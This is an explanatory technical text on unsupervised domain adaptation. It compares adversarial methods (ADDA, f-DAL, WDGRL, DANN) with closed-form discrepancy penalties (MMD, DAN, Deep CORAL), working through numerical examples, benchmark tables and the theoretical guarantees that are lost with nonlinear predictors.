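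### Flipped labels and separate encoders

GAN researchers had already found a partial remedy, in which the generator minimises a loss with the labels swapped instead of maximising the discriminator's loss. In a DANN, the encoder would minimise −log(1 − d(z)) on target examples, as if they came from the source. In the worked example with the confident domain classifier, this gives a gradient of about 10 instead of 0.0005, in the same direction. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) points out that training with this loss is not gradient descent on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so it need not stall where the divergence is flat. Arjovsky and Bottou agreed that swapping the labels avoids saturation but found that the updates still became very unstable as the discriminator improved.

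Ganin and Lempitsky tried swapped labels in their original experiments and saw no significant improvement. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, combined them with a second change, a separate encoder for each domain. Their method (ADDA) has three stages:

1. Train a source encoder and a predictor on the labelled source data, then freeze both.
2. Copy the source encoder to initialise a target encoder. Train the copy against a domain classifier, using flipped labels, until its features resemble those of the frozen source encoder.
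3. Classify target examples with the target encoder and the source predictor.

Freezing the source encoder gives the target encoder a fixed distribution to match. If both distributions moved, training with flipped domain labels could make them swap places. The domain classifier would then only need to reverse its answers, and the cycle could start again. Using two encoders also means that one network doesn't have to handle two very different kinds of image. But the target encoder is trained without class labels, so it may map images to features of the wrong class. Starting it as a copy of the source encoder reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

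Tzeng and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, SVHN and USPS, a collection of handwritten digits from US mail.

| Method | MNIST → USPS | USPS → MNIST | SVHN → MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only baseline | 75.2% | 57.1% | 60.1% |
| Gradient reversal | 77.1% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
| ADDA | 89.4% | 90.1% | 76.0% |

ADDA beat gradient reversal by 17 points from USPS to MNIST but by only about 2 from SVHN to MNIST. For the SVHN comparison, the ADDA paper uses the gradient reversal result reported by Ganin and colleagues instead of a new run. ADDA changes both the loss and the encoders, so these results don't show which change helped.

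In a harder test, ADDA adapted a classifier from colour photographs of indoor objects to depth images. It raised accuracy from the baseline's 13.9% to 21.1%, compared with 46.8% for a network trained on labelled depth images. Accuracy on counters rose from 2.9% to 44.7%, but neither the baseline nor ADDA recognised any examples of three other classes.

### Other divergences

The Jensen-Shannon divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences. Each member averages a convex function φ of the ratio p_S(z)/p_T(z) over the target distribution, with φ(1) = 0 so that identical distributions have a divergence of 0. In *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved a bound on target error for the whole family and derived a training method, f-DAL, from it. One member they tried was the Pearson χ² divergence, for which φ(r) = (r − 1)².

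They also changed the domain classifier. In f-DAL it has the same architecture as the predictor, with one output per class, and for each example the method uses only the output for the class that the predictor chose. It can therefore learn one way of separating the domains for images that look like chairs and another for images that look like lamps. DANN amounts to the special case in which the predictor always chooses the same class. (Other methods condition the adversary on the classes more directly.)

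On Office-Home, Acuna and colleagues report accuracies of 57.6% for DANN, 66.8% for f-DAL with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and 68.3% for f-DAL with Pearson χ². Most of the gain came with the new domain classifier, and changing the divergence added 1.5 points.

However, the DANN figure is probably too low. Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, reran DANN on four of the twelve Office-Home tasks with the same kind of network, a 50-layer ResNet. DANN averaged 57.7% on these tasks, compared with 49.9% in the older results and 60.3% for f-DAL with Pearson χ². Against the newer run, f-DAL's advantage shrinks from about 10 points to less than 3. Small implementation details can account for differences of this size. For a related method, Rangwani and colleagues attributed a rise from 63.8% to 68.4% to a normalisation layer in the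 domain classifier.

The theory also has a gap. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) notes that f-DAL's bound contains the absolute value of a difference, but its training objective drops the absolute value, so the quantity that training reduces can be smaller than the one in the bound.

In principle, using a different f-divergence does not solve the problem of separated domains either. Every f-divergence depends only on density ratios, which no longer change with distance once the domains stop overlapping. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, noting that moving one distribution closer to the other should count as progress. A Wasserstein critic detects this progress because it estimates how far the features would have to move.

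### Better solvers for the game

Even when gradients are strong rather than vanishing, simultaneous updates can circle an equilibrium instead of reaching it. In a simple adversarial game, one player chooses a to minimise the product ab and the other chooses b to maximise it. The equilibrium is a = b = 0, but simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from it. With a learning rate of 0.1, a thousand steps multiply the distance from the equilibrium by about 145.

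In *Domain Adversarial Training*, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) analysed DANN-style training as a game between three players: the encoder, the predictor and the domain classifier. They assumed an equilibrium that the players would reach if they took infinitely small steps. They showed that gradient descent, which takes finite steps, can lose this guarantee unless the learning rate stays below a limit. This may explain why the method is so sensitive to the learning rate.

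Their remedy comes from numerical methods for solving differential equations. Gradient descent corresponds to Euler's method, the simplest solver, which follows the current slope for a whole step. A second-order Runge–Kutta solver also uses the slope further along. Heun's method, for example, takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, then returns to the starting point and moves along the average of the old and new gradients. In the simple game above, a thousand such steps increase the distance from the equilibrium by only about 1%.

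In experiments with existing adversarial methods, these solvers improved accuracy by up to 3.5% and needed less than half as many iterations. But each iteration computes at least two gradients instead of one, so computing time falls by less than the number of iterations does. The proofs assume that every step uses the full dataset, and the evidence for training on small batches is experimental.

### Smoothing the task loss

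Rangwani and colleagues studied the shape of the label loss around the solution. Small changes to the weights raise the loss much more at a sharp minimum than at a smooth one. They found that adversarial training was more stable and target accuracy was higher when the label loss was smooth.

Smooth domain-adversarial training (SDAT) first moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the label loss fastest. It then computes the gradient of the label loss there and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights around which the label loss stays low. SDAT uses the ordinary gradient for the domain loss.

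On four Office-Home tasks, adding SDAT to DANN raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and by about 1 point with a ResNet. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) presents the same method and reports similar gains for a class-conditional adversary, 3.1 points with a transformer and 1.1 with a ResNet.

Smoothing everything works less well. Rangwani and colleagues compared four versions of the class-conditional method on the task of adapting from art to clip art.

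| What they smoothed | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.3% |
| Label loss only | 55.7% |
| Domain loss only | 51.0% |
| Both | 54.9% |

Smoothing the domain loss made the domain classifier less accurate, so it gave the encoder a poorer estimate of the divergence. The method also needs a value for ρ, but the best value differed between datasets, and Rangwani and colleagues had no automatic way to choose it.

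The same study found that Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, ended at sharper minima and had a higher target error than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The researchers suggest this is why most adversarial adaptation methods use plain SGD.

### Stability in recent work

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have not settled on any of these remedies. *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026), a study of medical imaging, uses the gradient reversal layer with the original schedule for λ, including the untuned constant 10. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Network and Explainable AI for Reducing Tissue-of-Origin Signal* (2025), which predicts cancer mortality, keeps λ fixed. It also uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, and reports that this helped stabilise training, contrary to what Rangwani and colleagues'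 work would suggest. The two works cover very different data and networks, so the best optimiser may depend on the task.

Some newer designs change where the reversal acts. In *Self-Paced Collaborative and Adversarial Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025), the lower layers learn features that reveal the domain, and only the higher layers learn features that hide it.

Other methods replace the adversary. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) warns that DANN is still sensitive to the λ schedule and to the relative capacities of the encoder and domain classifier, and can do worse than the source-only baseline. It proposes an adversarial method with no separate domain classifier. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), the adversary is a set of adjustable weights instead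 of a neural network. Over 20 repetitions, its gradients shrank smoothly at every learning rate tested, up to 0.1, with no sign of oscillation. A minimax objective can therefore be stable in practice, at least when the adversary is this simple.

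## How can the mismatch be computed by formula, without an adversary?

If an adversary is simple enough, a formula gives its optimal solution, so the adversary needs no training. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) comes from an adversary of this kind. It is the distance between two samples' averages after a fixed transformation.

### Kernels and mean embeddings

Two samples of numbers can have the same average but different spreads. We can detect this by replacing each number a with the vector φ(a) = (1, √2·a, a²) and averaging the vectors. The average vectors differ if either the means or the mean squares of the samples differ. If the source features are 0 and 1 and the target features are 2 and 3, the average vectors are (1, 0.71, 0.5) and (1, 3.54, 6.5), and the squared distance between them is 44.

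One can compute the same number without writing out the vectors, because a squared distance between averages depends only on inner products. The inner product of φ(a) and φ(b) is 1 + 2ab + a²b², which equals (1 + ab)². A kernel is a function k(a, b) that equals the inner product of φ(a) and φ(b) for some φ. The average of φ(z) over a distribution is its mean embedding, and the MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings. Adaptation methods usually minimise its square.

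This shortcut makes it possible to use a φ with infinitely many coordinates. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 when a and b are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls.

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed the MMD as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The differences it can detect depend on the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. With the kernel (1 + ab)², it is also zero for different distributions that share a mean and a variance.

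### An adversary solved by formula

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition. The MMD is the largest possible difference between the average of a function f over the source and its average over the target, where f has the form f(z) = ⟨w, φ(z)⟩ and the vector w has length at most 1. The function f plays the role of a domain classifier, giving high scores to source features and low scores to target features. Without the limit on w, multiplying f by a constant could make the difference arbitrarily large.

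Let μ_S and μ_T be the mean embeddings of the two domains. The average of an inner product is the inner product with the average, so

average of f over S − average of f over T = ⟨w, μ_S − μ_T⟩.

An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, and it reaches that limit when the vectors point the same way. The best w is therefore μ_S − μ_T divided by its own length, and the maximum is ‖μ_S − μ_T‖, the distance between the mean embeddings. The function that reaches it is the witness function,

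f*(t) = [average of k(z, t) over S − average of k(z, t) over T] / MMD.

For the four points above and a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the part in brackets is 0.73 at 0, 0.43 at 1, −0.43 at 2 and −0.73 at 3. It averages 0.58 over the source and −0.58 over the target. The difference, 1.16, is the squared MMD, so the MMD is 1.08. A domain classifier would need many gradient steps to learn a similar function.

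*Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) uses the witness function to locate where two distributions differ, and shows why the squared MMD can be small when the mismatch affects only some of the data. If a fraction ε of one distribution comes from elsewhere and the rest matches the other distribution, the witness function is proportional to ε, but the squared MMD is proportional to ε². A mismatch in a tenth of the examples therefore produces a hundredth of the squared MMD that the same mismatch would produce in all of them.

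### Estimating it from samples

Multiplying out ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² gives three terms, which one can estimate from n source features zᵢ and n′ target features z′ⱼ:

MMD² ≈ (1/n²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/n′²) Σ k(z′ᵢ, z′ⱼ) − (2/nn′) Σ k(zᵢ, z′ⱼ).

The squared MMD is large when points are more similar to others in their own domain than to points in the other domain. In the example, it is 0.803 + 0.803 − 0.444 = 1.162.

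This estimate includes each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel, so it is too high on average. Leaving out these self-pairs and averaging over the rest removes the bias and gives 0.769 here. The unbiased estimate can be negative, although the true squared MMD cannot.

The bias matters more in training than in a single test. With n examples per domain, the bias is (1 − average source similarity)/n plus the same expression for the target. The encoder can reduce both terms by pulling the features within each domain closer together, without matching the domains to each other. This effect is strongest in small batches.

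Computing all the pairs takes time proportional to (n + n′)². Gretton and colleagues therefore also give a linear-time estimate. It divides the data into separate groups of two source points z₁ and z₂ and two target points z′₁ and z′₂, and averages this quantity over the groups:

k(z₁, z₂) + k(z′₁, z′₂) − k(z₁, z′₂) − k(z₂, z′₁).

This estimate is unbiased but noisier. The four example points form one group, which gives 0.595 with the target points in the order 2, 3 and 0.942 in the order 3, 2. Their average, 0.769, is the unbiased estimate from all the pairs.

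With 5,000 examples per domain, the full estimate needs about 50 million kernel values and the linear-time version needs 10,000. The saving matters less for the small batches used in deep learning. A batch of 64 source and 64 target examples has only 8,128 distinct pairs. If the features have 4,096 coordinates, computing all the distances takes about as many multiplications as passing two images through one fully connected layer of that width.

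### The width of the kernel

The kernel width affects both the value of the MMD and how useful it is for training. The last column of the table gives the rate at which the squared MMD falls as both target points in the example move towards the source. The estimates include self-pairs.

| Width σ | Squared MMD | Decrease per unit moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.59 |
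| 10 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

At width 0.1, every point is similar only to itself. The squared MMD is large, but a small movement of the features doesn't change it, so the encoder gets no useful gradient. A domain classifier that has become too accurate causes much the same problem. At width 10, all the points look alike, and the squared MMD is close to 0.04, the squared difference between the means divided by σ². This kernel gives a gradient over long distances but is barely sensitive to finer differences.

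As a compromise between these extremes, Gretton and colleagues use what they call a heuristic, setting σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. The right width also changes during training as the features move. If the target points were at 20 and 21, a width of 1 would give almost no gradient, while a width of 10 would give a gradient of 0.054.

Most deep methods therefore add several kernels together, so that at least one has a suitable width. An equal mixture of the three kernels in the table gives a gradient of 0.21 in the original example. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Generalization* (Ouyang and Key, 2021) used widths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, following earlier findings that mixtures of five or more widely spaced widths work well.

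### From fixed features to neural networks

The earlier methods used the MMD without deep learning. Pan, Tsang and colleagues (2011), in *Domain Adaptation via Transfer Component Analysis*, looked for a few combinations of fixed features, called transfer components, on which the two domains match. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of examples from both domains. Let L contain the weights from the three-term formula: 1/n² for source pairs, 1/n′² for target pairs and −1/nn′ for mixed pairs. Transfer component analysis (TCA) chooses a matrix W to minimise

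tr(WᵀKLKW) + μ tr(WᵀW), subject to WᵀKHKW = I,

where H subtracts the average. The first term is the squared MMD of the new features, and the second keeps W small. The constraint fixes the variance of each component and makes the components uncorrelated, which rules out the trivial answer W = 0. An eigenvalue calculation solves the problem, and any standard classifier can then use the components.

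Pan and colleagues give a two-dimensional example of why matching alone is not enough. One direction separates the classes but differs between the domains, while the other is noise that barely differs. Minimising the MMD alone would select the noise. TCA's variance requirement guards against this, but a high-variance component may still not be useful for the task. Pan and colleagues also had to assume that the labels depend on the matched components in the same way in both domains.

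In a neural network, the label loss can keep the features informative. Ghifary, Kleijn and Zhang (2014), in *Domain Adaptive Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, were the first to train a network with an MMD penalty. Their DaNN, which is unrelated to the adversarial DANN despite the name, has a single hidden layer of 256 units. Training alternates between mini-batch steps on the label loss and a step on the squared MMD using all the data. The MMD uses one Gaussian kernel, with a width based on the median distance between source examples.

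In *Deep Domain Confusion*, Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014) moved the penalty to AlexNet, which they first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added a layer of 256 units near the end and penalised the squared distance between that layer's average source and target outputs. This amounts to an MMD with the linear kernel k(a, b) = a·b, which compares only the means. They set the trade-off weight λ to 0.25 and warned that too high a value would pull all the points together.

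Deep Domain Confusion also used the MMD to choose the new layer's position and size. It put the layer after the existing layer with the lowest MMD, then tried sizes from 64 to 4,096 units and kept the one with the lowest MMD. That size did not give the highest target accuracy, but it did better than the extreme sizes.

On the Amazon to Webcam task from Office-31, Tzeng and colleagues reported 59.4% accuracy for deep domain confusion and 35.0% for DaNN. Most of this gap probably comes from the pre-trained network, since a classifier on fixed AlexNet features scored 52.2% with no adaptation. Long and colleagues later reran deep domain confusion with all the source images and a Gaussian kernel. It scored 61.8%, and an AlexNet fine-tuned on the source images alone scored 61.6%.

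### The deep adaptation network

Long and colleagues argued that one penalised layer and one kernel were not enough. Their deep adaptation network (DAN) builds on AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, fc6, fc7 and fc8. Earlier work had found that the first layers learn general features such as edges, while the last ones become specialised for the training task and transfer poorly. Long and colleagues froze the first three convolutional layers, fine-tuned the next two, and added an MMD penalty to each fully connected layer.

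The kernel is a weighted mixture of Gaussian kernels, k = Σ βᵤkᵤ, whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The 33 Gaussians have widths ranging from 1/16 to 16 times a base width, which is set from the median distance. DAN chooses the weights that make the difference between the domains as large as possible relative to the noise in its estimate. It alternates between choosing the weights and updating the network, using the linear-time estimate of the MMD.

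So DAN does contain an adversary, because the network minimises the discrepancy while the kernel weights make it easier to detect. But this adversary consists of only 33 weights, and a standard solver can find their best values exactly for the current features, so it is much easier to handle than a second neural network.

Long and colleagues tested each part of the method separately on Office-31.

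| Method | Amazon → Webcam | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only baseline | 61.6% | 70.1% |
| Many kernels, fc7 only | 63.2% | 71.1% |
| Many kernels, fc8 only | 63.8% | 71.3% |
| One kernel, three layers | 63.3% | 71.5% |
| Full DAN | 68.5% | 72.9% |

On average, the gains from using more kernels and more layers were roughly additive. On Amazon to Webcam, the combination raised accuracy by 6.9 points, much more than either change would suggest and by far the largest gain of the six tasks. Accuracy on the two easy tasks between Webcam and DSLR rose by 0.6 points in one direction and not at all in the other.

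On the two tasks Long and colleagues checked, the proxy distance was higher for DAN's features than for the raw inputs, meaning the domains were easier to tell apart. It was higher still for an unadapted network's features. As with the autoencoders for product reviews, learning better features increased the distance, and DAN's penalty only limited the increase.

Long and colleagues also bounded the target error in terms of the MMD. They based their bound on the uncorrected 2006 theorem, so it has the same gap.

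### Matching covariances

A simpler penalty compares how features vary together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, extended CORAL (correlation alignment), an earlier method that transformed fixed features, into a penalty for training a deep network:

D = ‖C_S − C_T‖²_F / 4d².

C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the d features in the source and the target. The squared Frobenius norm ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula has no kernel width to choose.

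Suppose the source features are the points (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the target features are (0, 2) and (2, 0). Both domains have the mean (1, 1), so deep domain confusion would give a penalty of zero. Each feature has a variance of 2 in both domains, but the covariance between the features is 2 in the source and −2 in the target. The covariance matrices therefore differ by 4 in each of their two off-diagonal entries, and D = (4² + 4²)/16 = 2.

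CORAL has the opposite weakness of ignoring any difference between the means, because calculating a covariance subtracts the mean. For source points 0 and 1 and target points 2 and 3, the penalty is zero even though the domains do not overlap. Apart from constants, CORAL is equivalent to an MMD with the kernel (a·b)², computed after subtracting each domain's mean.

The penalty is also unaffected by any difference in shape that leaves the covariances unchanged. Gretton and colleagues compared a Gaussian distribution with a Laplace distribution that had the same mean and variance but a sharper peak and heavier tails. CORAL's penalty would be zero, but the witness function for a Gaussian kernel was negative at the peak and in the tails, where the Laplace density was higher. Even a kernel that detects all such differences does not show whether the method has matched one class to another, so some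 later versions of the MMD compare the classes separately.

Sun and Saenko applied the penalty to AlexNet's 31 final outputs and set its weight so that the label loss and the penalty were about equal at the end of training. Average accuracy on Office-31 rose from 70.1% to 72.1%. The full DAN scored higher than Deep CORAL, at 72.9%. The 71.3% that their table gives for DAN is for a version that penalises only fc8.

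The same table shows the importance of learning the features as well as matching them. TCA averaged 56.9% on fixed features from a network fine-tuned on the source, well below the 70.1% the network achieved without adaptation. The original CORAL, which also works on fixed features, reached 70.4%.

Adaptive batch normalisation uses no penalty. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each feature and divides by its standard deviation. After training on the source, the adaptive version recalculates these means and standard deviations from target data. This matches the mean and standard deviation of each feature separately, so it would correct the shift from 0 and 1 to 2 and 3, which CORAL misses, but not the change in covariance in the two-dimensional example. *Domain Adaptive Transfer Learning for Fault Diagnosis* (Wang, Michau and Fink, 2019) compared it with MMD and DANN for detecting faults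 in machine bearings.

### The Wasserstein critic

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. In the four-point example, moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 gives a distance of 2. If the target points were at 20 and 21, the distance would be 20. Moving the target points one unit closer would reduce the distance by 1 in either case, so unlike the MMD with a narrow kernel, the Wasserstein distance gives a steady gradient at any separation.

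The Wasserstein distance, like the MMD, is the largest difference between the averages of a function over two domains, but the function can be any f whose slope stays between −1 and 1. In the example, f(t) = −t is one of the best choices. No simple formula gives the best function for many-dimensional features, so *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) trains a neural network, called the critic, to approximate it. This method is known as WDGRL.

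In each training step, WDGRL does the following:

1. It updates the critic five times to increase the difference between its average source and target outputs. A penalty, (‖∇f‖ − 1)², keeps the critic's slope close to 1. It applies at the source and target features and at random points on the lines between them.
2. It holds the critic fixed and updates the encoder to reduce both the label loss and the difference the critic has found. The slope penalty plays no part in this update.

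WDGRL therefore lies between the two families. It trains an adversary, but the adversary's score doesn't saturate, so training the adversary more thoroughly should improve the encoder's gradient rather than make it vanish. *Domain adaptation in application to gravitational lens finding* (2024) describes the same procedure and cites its steadier gradients between distant distributions as a reason to use it.

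Shen and colleagues also proved that

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + 2K · W(S, T) + e*,

where W is the Wasserstein distance and K is a limit on the slope of every predictor in H. Reducing W helps only if K doesn't grow to compensate, and the training objective includes W but not K.

### Formula or adversary?

The families differ in what the user must choose and in where the computing time goes.

| | MMD | Deep CORAL | WDGRL | DANN |
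|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it finds the discrepancy | Formula | Formula | Critic, several updates per encoder update | Domain classifier, trained alongside the encoder |
| Main choices besides λ | Kernel widths, layers | Layers | Critic, slope penalty, number of critic steps | Domain classifier, learning rates, schedule |
| What drives the extra cost | Pairs of examples | Pairs of features | Repeated critic updates | One extra network |
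| Gradient when the domains are far apart | Vanishes if every kernel is too narrow | Does not depend on the distance between means | Steady | Vanishes if the classifier is too accurate |

Formulas make training more stable because the encoder and the predictor minimise the same total loss. With small enough steps on the full data, that loss falls, so training doesn't cycle as it can with an adversary. Formulas also leave fewer parameters to train. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the domain classifier had about 1.3 million parameters, even though it took only 256 features as input, while the MMD penalty had no parameters.

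Small batches affect closed-form penalties more than they affect a domain classifier. *Joint Domain Alignment and Discriminative Feature Learning for Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) points out that CORAL aligns only the current batch at each step. In Office-31, a batch of 32 images per domain has about one image per class, so the mix of classes differs between the domains by chance, which adds to the measured mismatch. A domain classifier's weights carry over from earlier batches, which averages out some of this noise. CORAL needs especially large batches for wide layers, because the covariance matrix has 496 distinct entries for 31 features but more than 8 million for 4,096.

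The formulas also depend on the scale of the features, so the encoder can lower the penalties just by shrinking the features. If it divides every feature by 10 and the predictor multiplies its weights by 10, the predictions and the overlap between domains stay the same, but the squared difference between means falls by a factor of 100 and CORAL's penalty by a factor of 10,000. In the four-point example, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 would then give 0.039 instead of 1.16. The Wasserstein distance falls by a factor of 10, and K in the bound rises by the same factor.

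An ideal domain classifier could still tell the domains apart if the network shrank its features, since it could rescale its own weights. Setting the kernel width from the median distance between the current features similarly compensates for shrinking. Penalising the mismatch in the network's final outputs, as Deep CORAL and DAN do, also helps, because no later weights can undo the shrinking.

### Head-to-head results

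The original studies reported the following accuracies for transfer from Amazon to Webcam with AlexNet. The DANN accuracy is from the journal version of Ganin and colleagues' paper.

| Method | Source-only baseline | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep domain confusion, rerun by Long and colleagues | 61.6% | 61.8% | 0.2 |
| Deep CORAL | 61.6% | 66.4% | 4.8 |
| DAN | 61.6% | 68.5% | 6.9 |
| DANN | 64.2% | 73.0% | 8.8 |

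DANN leads DAN by 4.5 points, but more than half of that lead comes from a stronger baseline. The conference version of DANN scored 67.3%, below DAN. These figures are therefore weak evidence that an adversary works better than a formula.

Shen and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, giving every method the same small networks. They used twelve transfer tasks between categories of Amazon product reviews and twelve from Office-Caltech, which combines ten classes from Office-31 with images of the same classes from Caltech-256. For the image tasks, the networks took fixed AlexNet features as input.

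| Method | Product reviews | Office-Caltech |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only baseline | 77.8% | 85.4% |
| DANN | 80.7% | 87.7% |
| MMD, 19 kernels | 81.2% | 92.0% |
| CORAL | 82.2% | 90.8% |
| WDGRL | 82.4% | 92.7% |

Both formulas beat DANN on average in both sets of tasks. On the ten-class version of Amazon to Webcam, MMD scored 91.6% and DANN 77.8%, whereas DANN had scored higher in the original studies. WDGRL did best overall, but it led the better of the two formulas by only 0.3 points on reviews and 0.7 on images, and Shen and colleagues note that it requires more computation.

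Shen and colleagues searched over settings and reported the best result for each method, but a user without target labels might not be able to find those settings. They also trained every method with Adam, which Rangwani and colleagues later found to be worse than plain gradient descent for adversarial adaptation. This may partly explain DANN's poor results.

CORAL did better than MMD on reviews and worse on images. Shen and colleagues suggest that estimating covariances takes large samples, and most Office-Caltech domains have only hundreds of images. Batch size cannot explain the difference, because they used 32 examples per domain in both experiments, and the penalised layer was five times wider for reviews, where CORAL did better.

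Recent comparisons still include these older methods; *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) covers Deep CORAL, for example. Ouyang and Key tested DAN on tabular data instead of images. They first built an artificial problem with two inputs, either of which could predict the outcome. In the test data, they shifted or removed the values of the more reliable input. The mean squared error was 17.7 for an ordinary network, with or without reweighting the training examples, and 0.75 for DAN. Reweighting only changes how much each whole example counts, whereas a learned encoder can rely less on the damaged input.

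DAN's results on real data were mixed. It reduced the typical error in predicting bicycle rentals from 116.2 to 106.3. In detecting fraudulent payments, where guessing would score 50%, it scored 85.9% and the unadapted network scored 86.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

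## Which guarantees are lost when the predictor is not linear?

A small discrepancy limits the target error only for the predictors it covers. If these are linear, a formula sometimes gives the exact worst case over all of them. If they are neural networks, researchers have to use another network to search for the worst case, and they may not find it.

Suppose the encoder outputs a single feature z, which is normally distributed with mean 0 in both domains but has variance 1 in the source and 4 in the target. A threshold rule that labels examples "target" when z is above 1.36 gives that label to 8.7% of source examples and 24.8% of target examples. This gap of 0.16 is the largest that any threshold can produce. An interval rule that labels examples "target" both above 1.36 and below −1.36 produces a gap of 0.32. No rule can produce a larger gap, because the target density is higher than the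 source density in exactly these two tails.

### The containment condition

Let H_y be the class of functions that the label predictor can represent, and H_d the class that the domain classifier can represent. Ganin and colleagues note that preserving the theoretical guarantee requires

H_y ⊆ H_d.

Their simplest network meets this condition on two-class problems, because its output layer and domain classifier are both linear. With more classes, it can fail to meet the condition, because a linear output layer typically assigns a class to an intersection of several half-spaces, while a linear domain classifier can pick out only one half-space.

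In the Gaussian example, the bound can fail when the domain classifier is weaker. Suppose the label is 1 in the two tails and 0 in the middle, in both domains, and H_y contains interval rules and constant rules. The right interval rule makes no mistakes, so e* is 0. The bound must hold for every predictor in H_y, including "always 0", which has an error of 0.174 in the source and 0.497 in the target. If the domain classifier can use interval rules, it measures the full gap of 0.323, and the bound is 0.174 + 0.323 = 0.497, equal to the target error. If it can use only thresholds, it measures half that gap and gives a bound of 0.335, which is below the target error.

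The 2006 form of the theorem, on which Ganin and colleagues rely, doubles the domain classifier's gap, which happens to be just enough here but is not enough in general. If the source features are the odd numbers from 1 to 19 and the target features are the even numbers from 2 to 20, no threshold gives a gap above 0.1, but a rule that alternates between neighbouring numbers separates the domains completely.

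The corrected theorem's requirement about disagreements between predictors is even stricter. The rules "1 if z is above 1.36" and "1 if z is below −1.36" each use one threshold, but they disagree in both tails, and no single threshold can separate both tails from the middle.

### What a linear domain classifier can detect

Even if H_d contains a good rule, training may not find it. In the Gaussian example, logistic regression can represent the threshold at 1.36, but after training it assigns a probability of ½ to every feature value. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this result in *LEACE*. Two groups have the same mean feature vector exactly when no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction, whatever convex loss is used. They were studying how to remove a concept such as gender from a network's features, but the theorem also applies when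 the concept is the domain.

One direction follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. A linear classifier outputs w·z + b, so if both domains have mean m, its average output is w·m + b in both. Because the loss is convex, always outputting the constant w·m + b does at least as well as the classifier in each domain.

The other direction can be shown with logistic regression on equal numbers of examples from each domain. The best constant classifier assigns probability ½ to each domain. At w = 0, the derivative of the domain loss with respect to w is half the difference between the domain means. If the means differ, a small change in w lowers the loss, so the constant classifier is not the best linear one.

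With a linear domain classifier, the encoder of a domain-adversarial network therefore gets no useful signal once the means agree. In the Gaussian example, the best domain classifier has w = 0, so the encoder's gradient from it is also zero, although the variances differ by a factor of four. An ideal linear classifier fails to separate the domains on exactly those features for which the penalty in deep domain confusion, which compares only the means, is zero.

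Belrose and colleagues also give a formula that equalises the means without training an adversary. For two groups, it works as follows:

1. Rescale the features so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations.
2. Remove the one direction along which the group means differ.
3. Undo the rescaling.

Among all affine maps that equalise the means, this one changes the features least in mean squared distance. On features from the language model BERT, it reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance. It also ran about 100 times faster than a method that solves an adversarial game by gradient descent.

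One of the equivalent conditions in the theorem is that every linear classifier "exhibits statistical parity", which here means that its average raw output is the same for both groups. A thresholded classifier can still select unequal shares of the two groups, as the 8.7% and 24.8% above show. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out a similar limit for AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. Suppose source features are −1 two thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time, while target features are always 0. Both means are 0, yet the target example scores higher in two thirds of pairs.

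### Linear regression has an exact formula

If the predictor is a linear regression, one can compute the worst case exactly. Mansour and colleagues define the discrepancy for a given loss as the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors, between their average disagreement in one domain and in the other. For squared loss, the disagreement between w·z and w′·z is ((w − w′)·z)². Suppose every weight vector has length at most Λ. The difference u = w − w′ can then be any vector of length up to 2Λ, so

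disc(S, T) = max |uᵀ(M_T − M_S)u| over ‖u‖ ≤ 2Λ = 4Λ² ‖M_T − M_S‖₂.

M_S and M_T are the second-moment matrices, the averages of zzᵀ in the two domains. ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm, which for these matrices is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Mansour and colleagues derived the eigenvalue form for weights of length at most 1, and *Private Domain Adaptation from a Public Source* (2022) gives the version with Λ.

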